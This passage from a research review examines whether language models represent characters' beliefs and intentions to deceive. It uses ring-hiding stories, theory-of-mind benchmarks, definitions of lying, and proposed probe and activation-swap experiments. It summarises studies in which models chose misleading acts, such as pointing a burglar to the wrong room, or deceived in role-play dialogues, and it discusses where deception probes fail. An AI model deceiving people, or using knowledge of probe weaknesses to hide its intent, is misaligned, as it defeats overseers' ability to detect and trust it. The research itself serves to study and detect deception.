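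The researchers got better results when they had the models turn each story into a list of records of who learned what and who knew about it, and then used an ordinary program to answer the questions from the list. Accuracy on the main questions in the narrative stories averaged 76.6 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when the models wrote out their reasoning. When the researchers supplied correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining errors on that set came from the models' records.

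Second-order belief is more than two ordinary beliefs in a row, as one variation of this program shows. The variation steps backwards through the characters' own beliefs. In the story of the successful lie, it would start from the last change in Mara's belief about where the ring was, when she moved it to the tin, then find Tom's latest belief before that point and answer "drawer". That answer is wrong because Mara's view of what Tom believed changed later, when she lied to him, though her own belief about the ring stayed the same. On HopToM, this method lowered average accuracy by 39.9 points.

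### Where the wrong answers come from

*Beyond Belief Nesting* also examined the inner workings of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When the answer to a nested question matched the answer to a simpler question, Gemma was right 64 per cent of the time and Qwen 56 per cent. When there was no such match, both were right only 10 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that much of their success comes from shortcuts, though the two groups of questions may also differ in depth.

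On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave what the last person named actually believed. In the doubted lie, this wrong answer would be "drawer", which is what Tom believes, rather than what Mara thinks he believes.

On deeper questions, the models often made another kind of error, answering as if the chain of beliefs stopped early. When asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a model might say where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is. On fourth-order questions, 75 per cent of Gemma's errors and 50 per cent of Qwen3's matched the answer to a shortened chain.

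The researchers used segment hiding, described in the opening section, to find which part of the story these answers relied on. The table shows how much the natural log of the answer's probability fell.

| Hidden paragraph | Gemma, correct answers | Qwen3, correct answers | Gemma, answers to a shorter chain | Qwen3, answers to a shorter chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
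| One that settles a shorter chain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 11.2 |

A fall of 12.1 means that the answer became about 180,000 times less likely. The correct answers therefore depended on the right paragraph. The wrong answers depended on the paragraph that would have answered a shallower question, and hiding the right paragraph made almost no difference to them. The models had used evidence about the wrong belief, rather than weighing both pieces of evidence and choosing badly between them.

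This finding applies only indirectly to Mara and Tom. When a model is asked where Mara thinks Tom believes the ring is, the shorter chain contains only Mara, so the corresponding error is "tin", her own belief. The more common second-order error is "drawer", and the study doesn't report the same test for that kind of error. A researcher could run the test on the doubted lie. If a model wrongly answered "drawer", hiding the passage about Tom's doubts should make that answer much less likely, while hiding the passage where he seems convinced should have little effect.

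The study also used activation patching to test how the names in a question affect the answer. It took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name and copied the vector at various words and layers from one question into the other. Information about the changed name mostly went straight from that name to the last word without passing through the other names, and it did so at similar layers for all three name positions. This resembles Prakash and colleagues' account, in which a model carries references to the character and the object to the last word and uses them together to find the answer. The results give no sign that the model first works out Tom's belief at the word "Tom" and then adjusts it for Mara, though the researchers say their tests don't rule out intermediate nested representations.

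The doubted lie would allow a sharper version of this test. Suppose Lena knows that Tom was only pretending to believe Mara. The answer to "Where does Lena think Tom believes the ring is?" is then "drawer", while the answer to the same question about Mara is "vase". Copying the vector at "Mara" into the question about Lena should change the answer from "drawer" to "vase", even though Tom's belief hasn't changed. A model that did not use the first name would answer "drawer" with or without the copy.

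## The intention that the false belief arise

Mara can know that Tom is wrong about the ring without wanting him to be. She only wants to keep the ring dry in the unseen-move story, but in the hiding story she wants Tom not to find it. A model could track the ring, both characters' beliefs and Mara's second-order belief without error and still be unable to tell these stories apart, because it also needs some record of her goal.

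### Lying, misleading and making a mistake

The most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions, according to James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. So Mara lies in the mistaken liar story, where her statement turns out to be true, and in the doubted lie story, where Tom doesn't believe her statement. She doesn't lie in the honest mistake story, because she believes what she says, or in the hiding story, because she says nothing.

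Definitions of deception vary more. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) summarise the debate in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. The traditional definition is "to cause to believe what is false", which critics find too broad because it includes honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore require the deceiver to act intentionally. Abdulhai and colleagues read Chisholm and Feehan's *The intent to deceive* (1977) as also allowing for deception that keeps someone from acquiring a true belief or lets them continue with a false one.

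The versions of the ring story separate these ideas.

| Version | Does Mara lie? | Does she cause Tom to have a false belief about where the ring is? | Does she mean him to have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | no | no | no |
| Lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | no |
| Unseen move | no | yes, by moving the ring | no |
| Hiding | no | yes, by moving the ring | yes |
| Doubted lie | yes | yes, but only by moving the ring | yes |
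| Mistaken liar | yes | no | yes |

The last column shows whether Mara is a deceiver in the sense used so far. Lying matches it in every case except hiding, but other stories also separate lying from the intention to mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Mary means to mislead John without saying anything she believes to be false. A servant who knows his employer is at home may tell a visitor "Madam is not at home" without meaning to mislead, because he expects the visitor to understand only that this is a bad time to call.

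The false belief that a deceiver wants to cause may also differ from what she says. The encyclopedia describes a crime boss who suspects that one of his henchmen is a police informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this, but doesn't expect the henchman to believe it. A label for intention therefore has to specify who means to mislead whom, and about what. A probe that detects only that somebody in the story intends to deceive would not be enough.

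### Foreseeing a false belief and intending it

In the unseen move, Mara foresees that Tom will be wrong, but when she hides the ring, she intends him to be wrong. If Tom were watching, she would still put the ring in the tin to keep it dry, but she would wait until he left if she wanted to hide it. If he later asked where it was, she would tell him if she had only wanted to keep it dry, and avoid telling him if she had hidden it.

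*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) similarly defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome", citing earlier work that includes a 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues. Someone who deceives in this way acts in order to change what the other believes. A poker player who bluffs, for instance, would play differently if she expected her opponent to react differently.

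This causal test can miss an intention that Mara has. If she wants both to keep the ring dry and to hide it, and either reason would be enough, she would move it even with Tom watching. Stories with mixed motives are best left out of a first experiment.

Mara hides the ring so that Tom won't find it, and it might suit her just as well if he had no idea where it was. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must aim at a false belief or may aim only to prevent a true one, according to the abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If it must aim at a false belief, the story needs a detail that makes Tom's error useful to Mara. For example, she might need him to spend ten minutes emptying the drawer while she carries the tin out to the car.

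The deceiver's intention to mislead also differs from the goal it serves. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) uses a definition that requires the deceiver to benefit from the false belief, which would exclude someone who hides a present for the other person's sake. This definition also makes an intention to mislead easy to confuse with selfishness or ill will. The four stories below separate the intention from these motives. In all of them, the ring is in the tin, Tom thinks it is in the drawer, and Mara knows both facts.

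| Mara's attitude to Tom | She needs Tom to be wrong | She doesn't care whether he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly | She wants to sell the ring before he misses it | She wants to stop him wearing it, so she locks the tin and keeps the key |
| Friendly | She has had the ring engraved as a birthday surprise | She wants to keep the ring dry |

A probe that detects only whether Mara is unfriendly classifies her intention correctly 50 per cent of the time when there are equal numbers of each story, but it could score 100 per cent on a collection where every deceiver is a thief or a cheat.

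### Writing the pair without giving the purpose away

Spoken lies are a poor test for intention, because intention can be inferred from other information. In the eight-story collection from the section on the deceiver's knowledge, Mara means to mislead Tom exactly when the place she names differs from where she believes the ring is. A nonlinear probe with access to those two places could score 100 per cent while detecting only that Mara says something she doesn't believe. The unseen move and hiding avoid this problem because Mara doesn't speak.

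However, the wording of these stories can give the answer away too. If one story says that Mara moved the ring "to keep it dry" and the other "so that he will not find it", a probe needs only to recognise the phrase. The verb "hid" would have the same effect. One solution is to put both motives in every story and change who has them:

- Mara worries that damp will spoil the ring, and Lena would rather Tom did not find it. While Tom and Lena are out, Mara moves the ring from the drawer to the tin.
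- Lena worries that damp will spoil the ring, and Mara would rather Tom did not find it. While Tom and Lena are out, Mara moves the ring from the drawer to the tin.

The two texts contain the same words, and each character's belief about where the ring is doesn't change between them. Only the second gives Mara a reason to want Tom misled. A probe could still classify both correctly from the name next to "would rather", so the collection also needs stories in which Lena moves the ring while Mara is out.

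| Who moves the ring? | Who would rather Tom did not find it? | Does the person who moves it mean to mislead Tom? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Mara | yes |
| Mara | Lena | no |
| Lena | Mara | no |
| Lena | Lena | yes |

As in Noor's story, a linear probe that had only the two separate names could score at most 75 per cent.

A probe that scored higher might still be detecting a wish rather than an intention. To separate the two, the collection should include the locked-tin story, in which Mara wants to keep the ring from Tom but doesn't need him to believe anything false. People should also read the stories before anyone trains a probe on them, because some readers may suspect that Mara moves the ring as a favour to Lena, in which case the label would be wrong.

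Like a probe for the victim's belief, a probe for intention should be tested on other ways of deceiving. For spoken lies, the honest mistake would be a useful control, because Mara says the same words in both.

### What a swap should change

Researchers could intervene by copying part of the model's activations from a hiding story into its activations for the unseen-move story. If that part encodes Mara's purpose, the swap should change what the model predicts she will do next, but not the beliefs it attributes to each character.

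| How the text continues | Unseen move | Hiding | Unseen move after a successful swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The ring is in the" | tin | tin | tin |
| "Mara thinks the ring is in the" | tin | tin | tin |
| "Tom thinks the ring is in the" | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| "Mara thinks Tom thinks the ring is in the" | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| "Tom asks Mara where the ring is, and she says it is in the" | tin | drawer | drawer |

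The first four rows are controls. If the swap simply made the model more likely to write "drawer", the first two answers would change too. In the last row, Mara could also name a place not mentioned in the story, so researchers should measure how far the probability of "tin" falls.

Taking the activations from a different story would be better still, such as one in which someone moves a letter from a desk to a shoebox so that a colleague won't find it. If the copied part encoded the answer, the model would have Mara say that the ring is in the desk. She would say "drawer", the false answer that fits her own story, if it encoded the purpose. Steele and colleagues used an anchor with a different colour for the same reason.

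### Why predicting text might reward tracking intentions

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that representing an author's intentions can help a language model predict text, which is all it is trained to do. Writers' beliefs, desires and intentions affect which words come next, so a model that infers these states from the text so far can predict the rest better. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of these states, and that the representations influence what the models write.

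He demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth word-like unit of an article identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for authors who believed A, it wrote statements from A 89 per cent of the time. The experiment shows how a model can learn to represent an author's beliefs, but the encyclopedia's authors only list statements and have no plans.

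Andreas's claim also covers "other agents mentioned within" a text, which would include Mara. In his example, which a GPT-3 model completed, Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. But his main experiments and case studies are about the people who produce a text or the state of objects in it, not characters' purposes.

The argument extends to characters only in part. Mara doesn't write the story, so her intention affects the next word only if the author makes her act on it. Suppose that half of a model's training stories are like the unseen move and half are like hiding. Tom asks where the ring is, and Mara names its real place 90 per cent of the time in the unseen move and 10 per cent of the time in hiding. If the model ignores her purpose, its best prediction is 50 per cent for each answer, which costs it 1 bit per answer on the usual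 measure of prediction error. If it tracks her purpose, the cost is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

So tracking what Mara wants would help the model predict only the few words that depend on it. A simpler habit, such as treating her as a villain, might give most of the same benefit. Writers also often state a character's purpose explicitly, and the model can then refer back to those words instead of inferring the purpose.

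### Models that choose the misleading act

In July 2023, Hagendorff tested whether ten language models would choose a misleading act when it served an aim. In one task, the model is in a house with a burglar who wants to steal an expensive item and asks which room holds it. The prompt includes the sentence "You want to avoid this", and the model has to choose which of two rooms to point out. GPT-4 chose the wrong room in 98.3 per cent of cases. In a similar task, it had to label one of two boxes, and it chose the misleading box every time. Older models such as GPT-2 chose at random.

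A model could succeed in these tasks without considering the burglar's beliefs, by following a simple rule of pointing thieves to the wrong place. That rule fails in Hagendorff's harder tasks. A friend warns the model that the burglar knows it plans to recommend the wrong room, so the model must now point out the right one to mislead him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a double bluff, a true statement that the speaker expects the hearer to disbelieve. GPT-4 managed this in only 11.7 per cent of cases with the rooms and 62.1 per cent with the boxes. When prompted to reason step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, it succeeded in 70.0 and 72.9 per cent.

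The prompt supplied the aim in these tasks, so the models didn't have to infer an intention. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and the stated aim, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option in 17.1 per cent of cases on average. He uses "deception" to describe patterns of behaviour and makes no claims about the models' inner states. The models are more than three years old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

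Later work has studied conversations instead of single choices. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models play roles, such as the seller of a house and a trusting buyer, and measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the truth. This measure matched human judgements of deception more closely than the others they tested. They report that eight models behaved deceptively in about 26 per cent of their turns even when the prompt gave them a harmless-seeming aim. But a measure based on the listener's beliefs can't show intention. It would give the lie and the honest mistake the same score, since both leave Tom equally wrong, and it would miss the mistaken liar, who leaves Tom with a true belief.

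### Reading desires and intentions from dialogue

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for speakers' mental states. They used the belief-desire-intention framework, which explains people's actions by what they think, want and plan. They ran LLaMA-3 models on real negotiations, some about dividing food, water and firewood, and others about the prices of second-hand goods.

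In the picnic negotiations, linear probes identified both negotiators' mental states correctly in at most 5 per cent of cases. LatentQA, which trains a second language model to answer questions about the first model's activations, reached 46 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model. LatentQA's price predictions explained up to 98 per cent of the variation.

LatentQA's success is hard to interpret because the second model receives the activations for every word of the dialogue and may work out the answer itself, even if the first model never did. A simple probe is less able to do this, and here it mostly failed. Jafari and colleagues also changed the activations to strengthen the information about mental states, and report that responses from the altered 3- and 8-billion-parameter models won 63 and 67 per cent of comparisons. This suggests the information can help a model write a reply.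 Negotiators sometimes bluff, but the reported accuracies don't separate an intention to mislead from any other state of mind.

### A goal that can travel between programs

The most detailed evidence about goals inside a model comes from programming. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a model a list of two to four steps and had it write code for them in order. They looked for an internal state that appears before the model starts a step, works through different means in different settings, and lasts while the model carries out the step.

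To find this state, they ran a model on pairs of tasks in different programming languages, such as checking for palindromes in C++ and for repeated letters in Python. They then searched for attention heads whose outputs would make the model start checking for palindromes in Python when copied from the first run to the second. Copying the code itself wouldn't have worked, because the languages differ. They selected 122 heads in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Using these heads' outputs, they got the model to describe the next step correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before its code began. Copying the same outputs into a program in another language triggered the right operation in up to 96 per cent of cases, although a language model judged the results and gave credit for partly correct code.

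The model has other routes to the goal besides these 122 heads. When the researchers cut the heads off from the task description and the code, the model could still do most of its work. Its performance fell sharply only when they cut off a larger set of 250 heads.

This goal is the model's own next step, stated in the prompt. It isn't a character's goal and doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. The method would still suit Mara's intention to mislead Tom, which she should also be able to carry out by different means. Researchers could copy the model's internal state from a story where she moves the ring into one where she can only speak. She should then lie if the copied state represents the intention, but still answer honestly if it represents a plan to move something.

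Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model works out what remains to be done by comparing the task description with the code written so far, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. If a model treats Mara's purpose in the same way, it may return to "would rather Tom did not find it" only when she has to act. A probe at the end of the story might then find no sign of her purpose, even though the model would have her lie as soon as Tom asked.

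### Probes for a model's own deceit

Several teams have trained probes to detect deception in a model's own writing. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that such probes can capture intent. They gave Gemma 2 9B each factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person and to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the probe learned to distinguish the two. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished sentence was true.

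The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the result would also fit probes that detect the instructions themselves, such as a trace of the word "deceptive". On ten other datasets, the standard probe had an average score of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Choosing the best probe for each dataset afterwards raised the average to 0.797. If the probes capture intent, they don't capture a single kind common to all deception.

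In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They explicitly don't aim to detect deceptive intent or true statements that mislead. If such a probe worked for characters, it would detect the lie, the doubted lie and the mistaken liar, since their definition doesn't require the statement to be false. It would miss hiding and Mary's reply about Valentino, and it would wrongly flag the polite servant.

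Smith and colleagues explain why labels for a model's own intent are hard to get. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One clue to whether it intends to mislead is whether it changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to act as a deceptive character may be playing a part without aiming to mislead the reader. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

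Stories remove much of this difficulty because the author decides whether Mara means to mislead Tom. Story characters are therefore good subjects for testing whether a model can represent an intention to deceive at all.

When a model itself deceives, its internal activity depends partly on whether it was told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where a prompt told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive with cases where it only had an incentive to. The directions for made-up answers in the two cases had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and about 0.01 is chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98 per cent accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 per cent on spontaneous deception. Luikham also found that the best directions for changing the model's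 behaviour came from the last word of the prompt, even though a probe for spontaneous deception was close to chance there. Researchers who used only probes to search for Mara's intention could therefore look in the wrong place.

Work on role-play suggests that a character's state of mind can shape a model's text without becoming the model's own. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. This raised a truth probe's score for the figures' mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. If intentions behave like beliefs, a probe for the model's own deceit might not respond when the model writes about Mara's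 deceit.

None of these studies trains a probe on whether one character means another to believe something false, or swaps activations between two stories in which all the beliefs match and only the purpose differs. The existing deception probes could be tested on such a pair without retraining. Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier probes of this kind often flagged harmless fiction, so a high score on the hiding story alone would mean little. If the score were equally high on the unseen move, the probe would be responding to fiction or to Tom's false belief. If it were reliably higher on hiding, with the wording matched and both motives in every story, that would be the first sign that one direction is active both when the model deceives and when Mara does.
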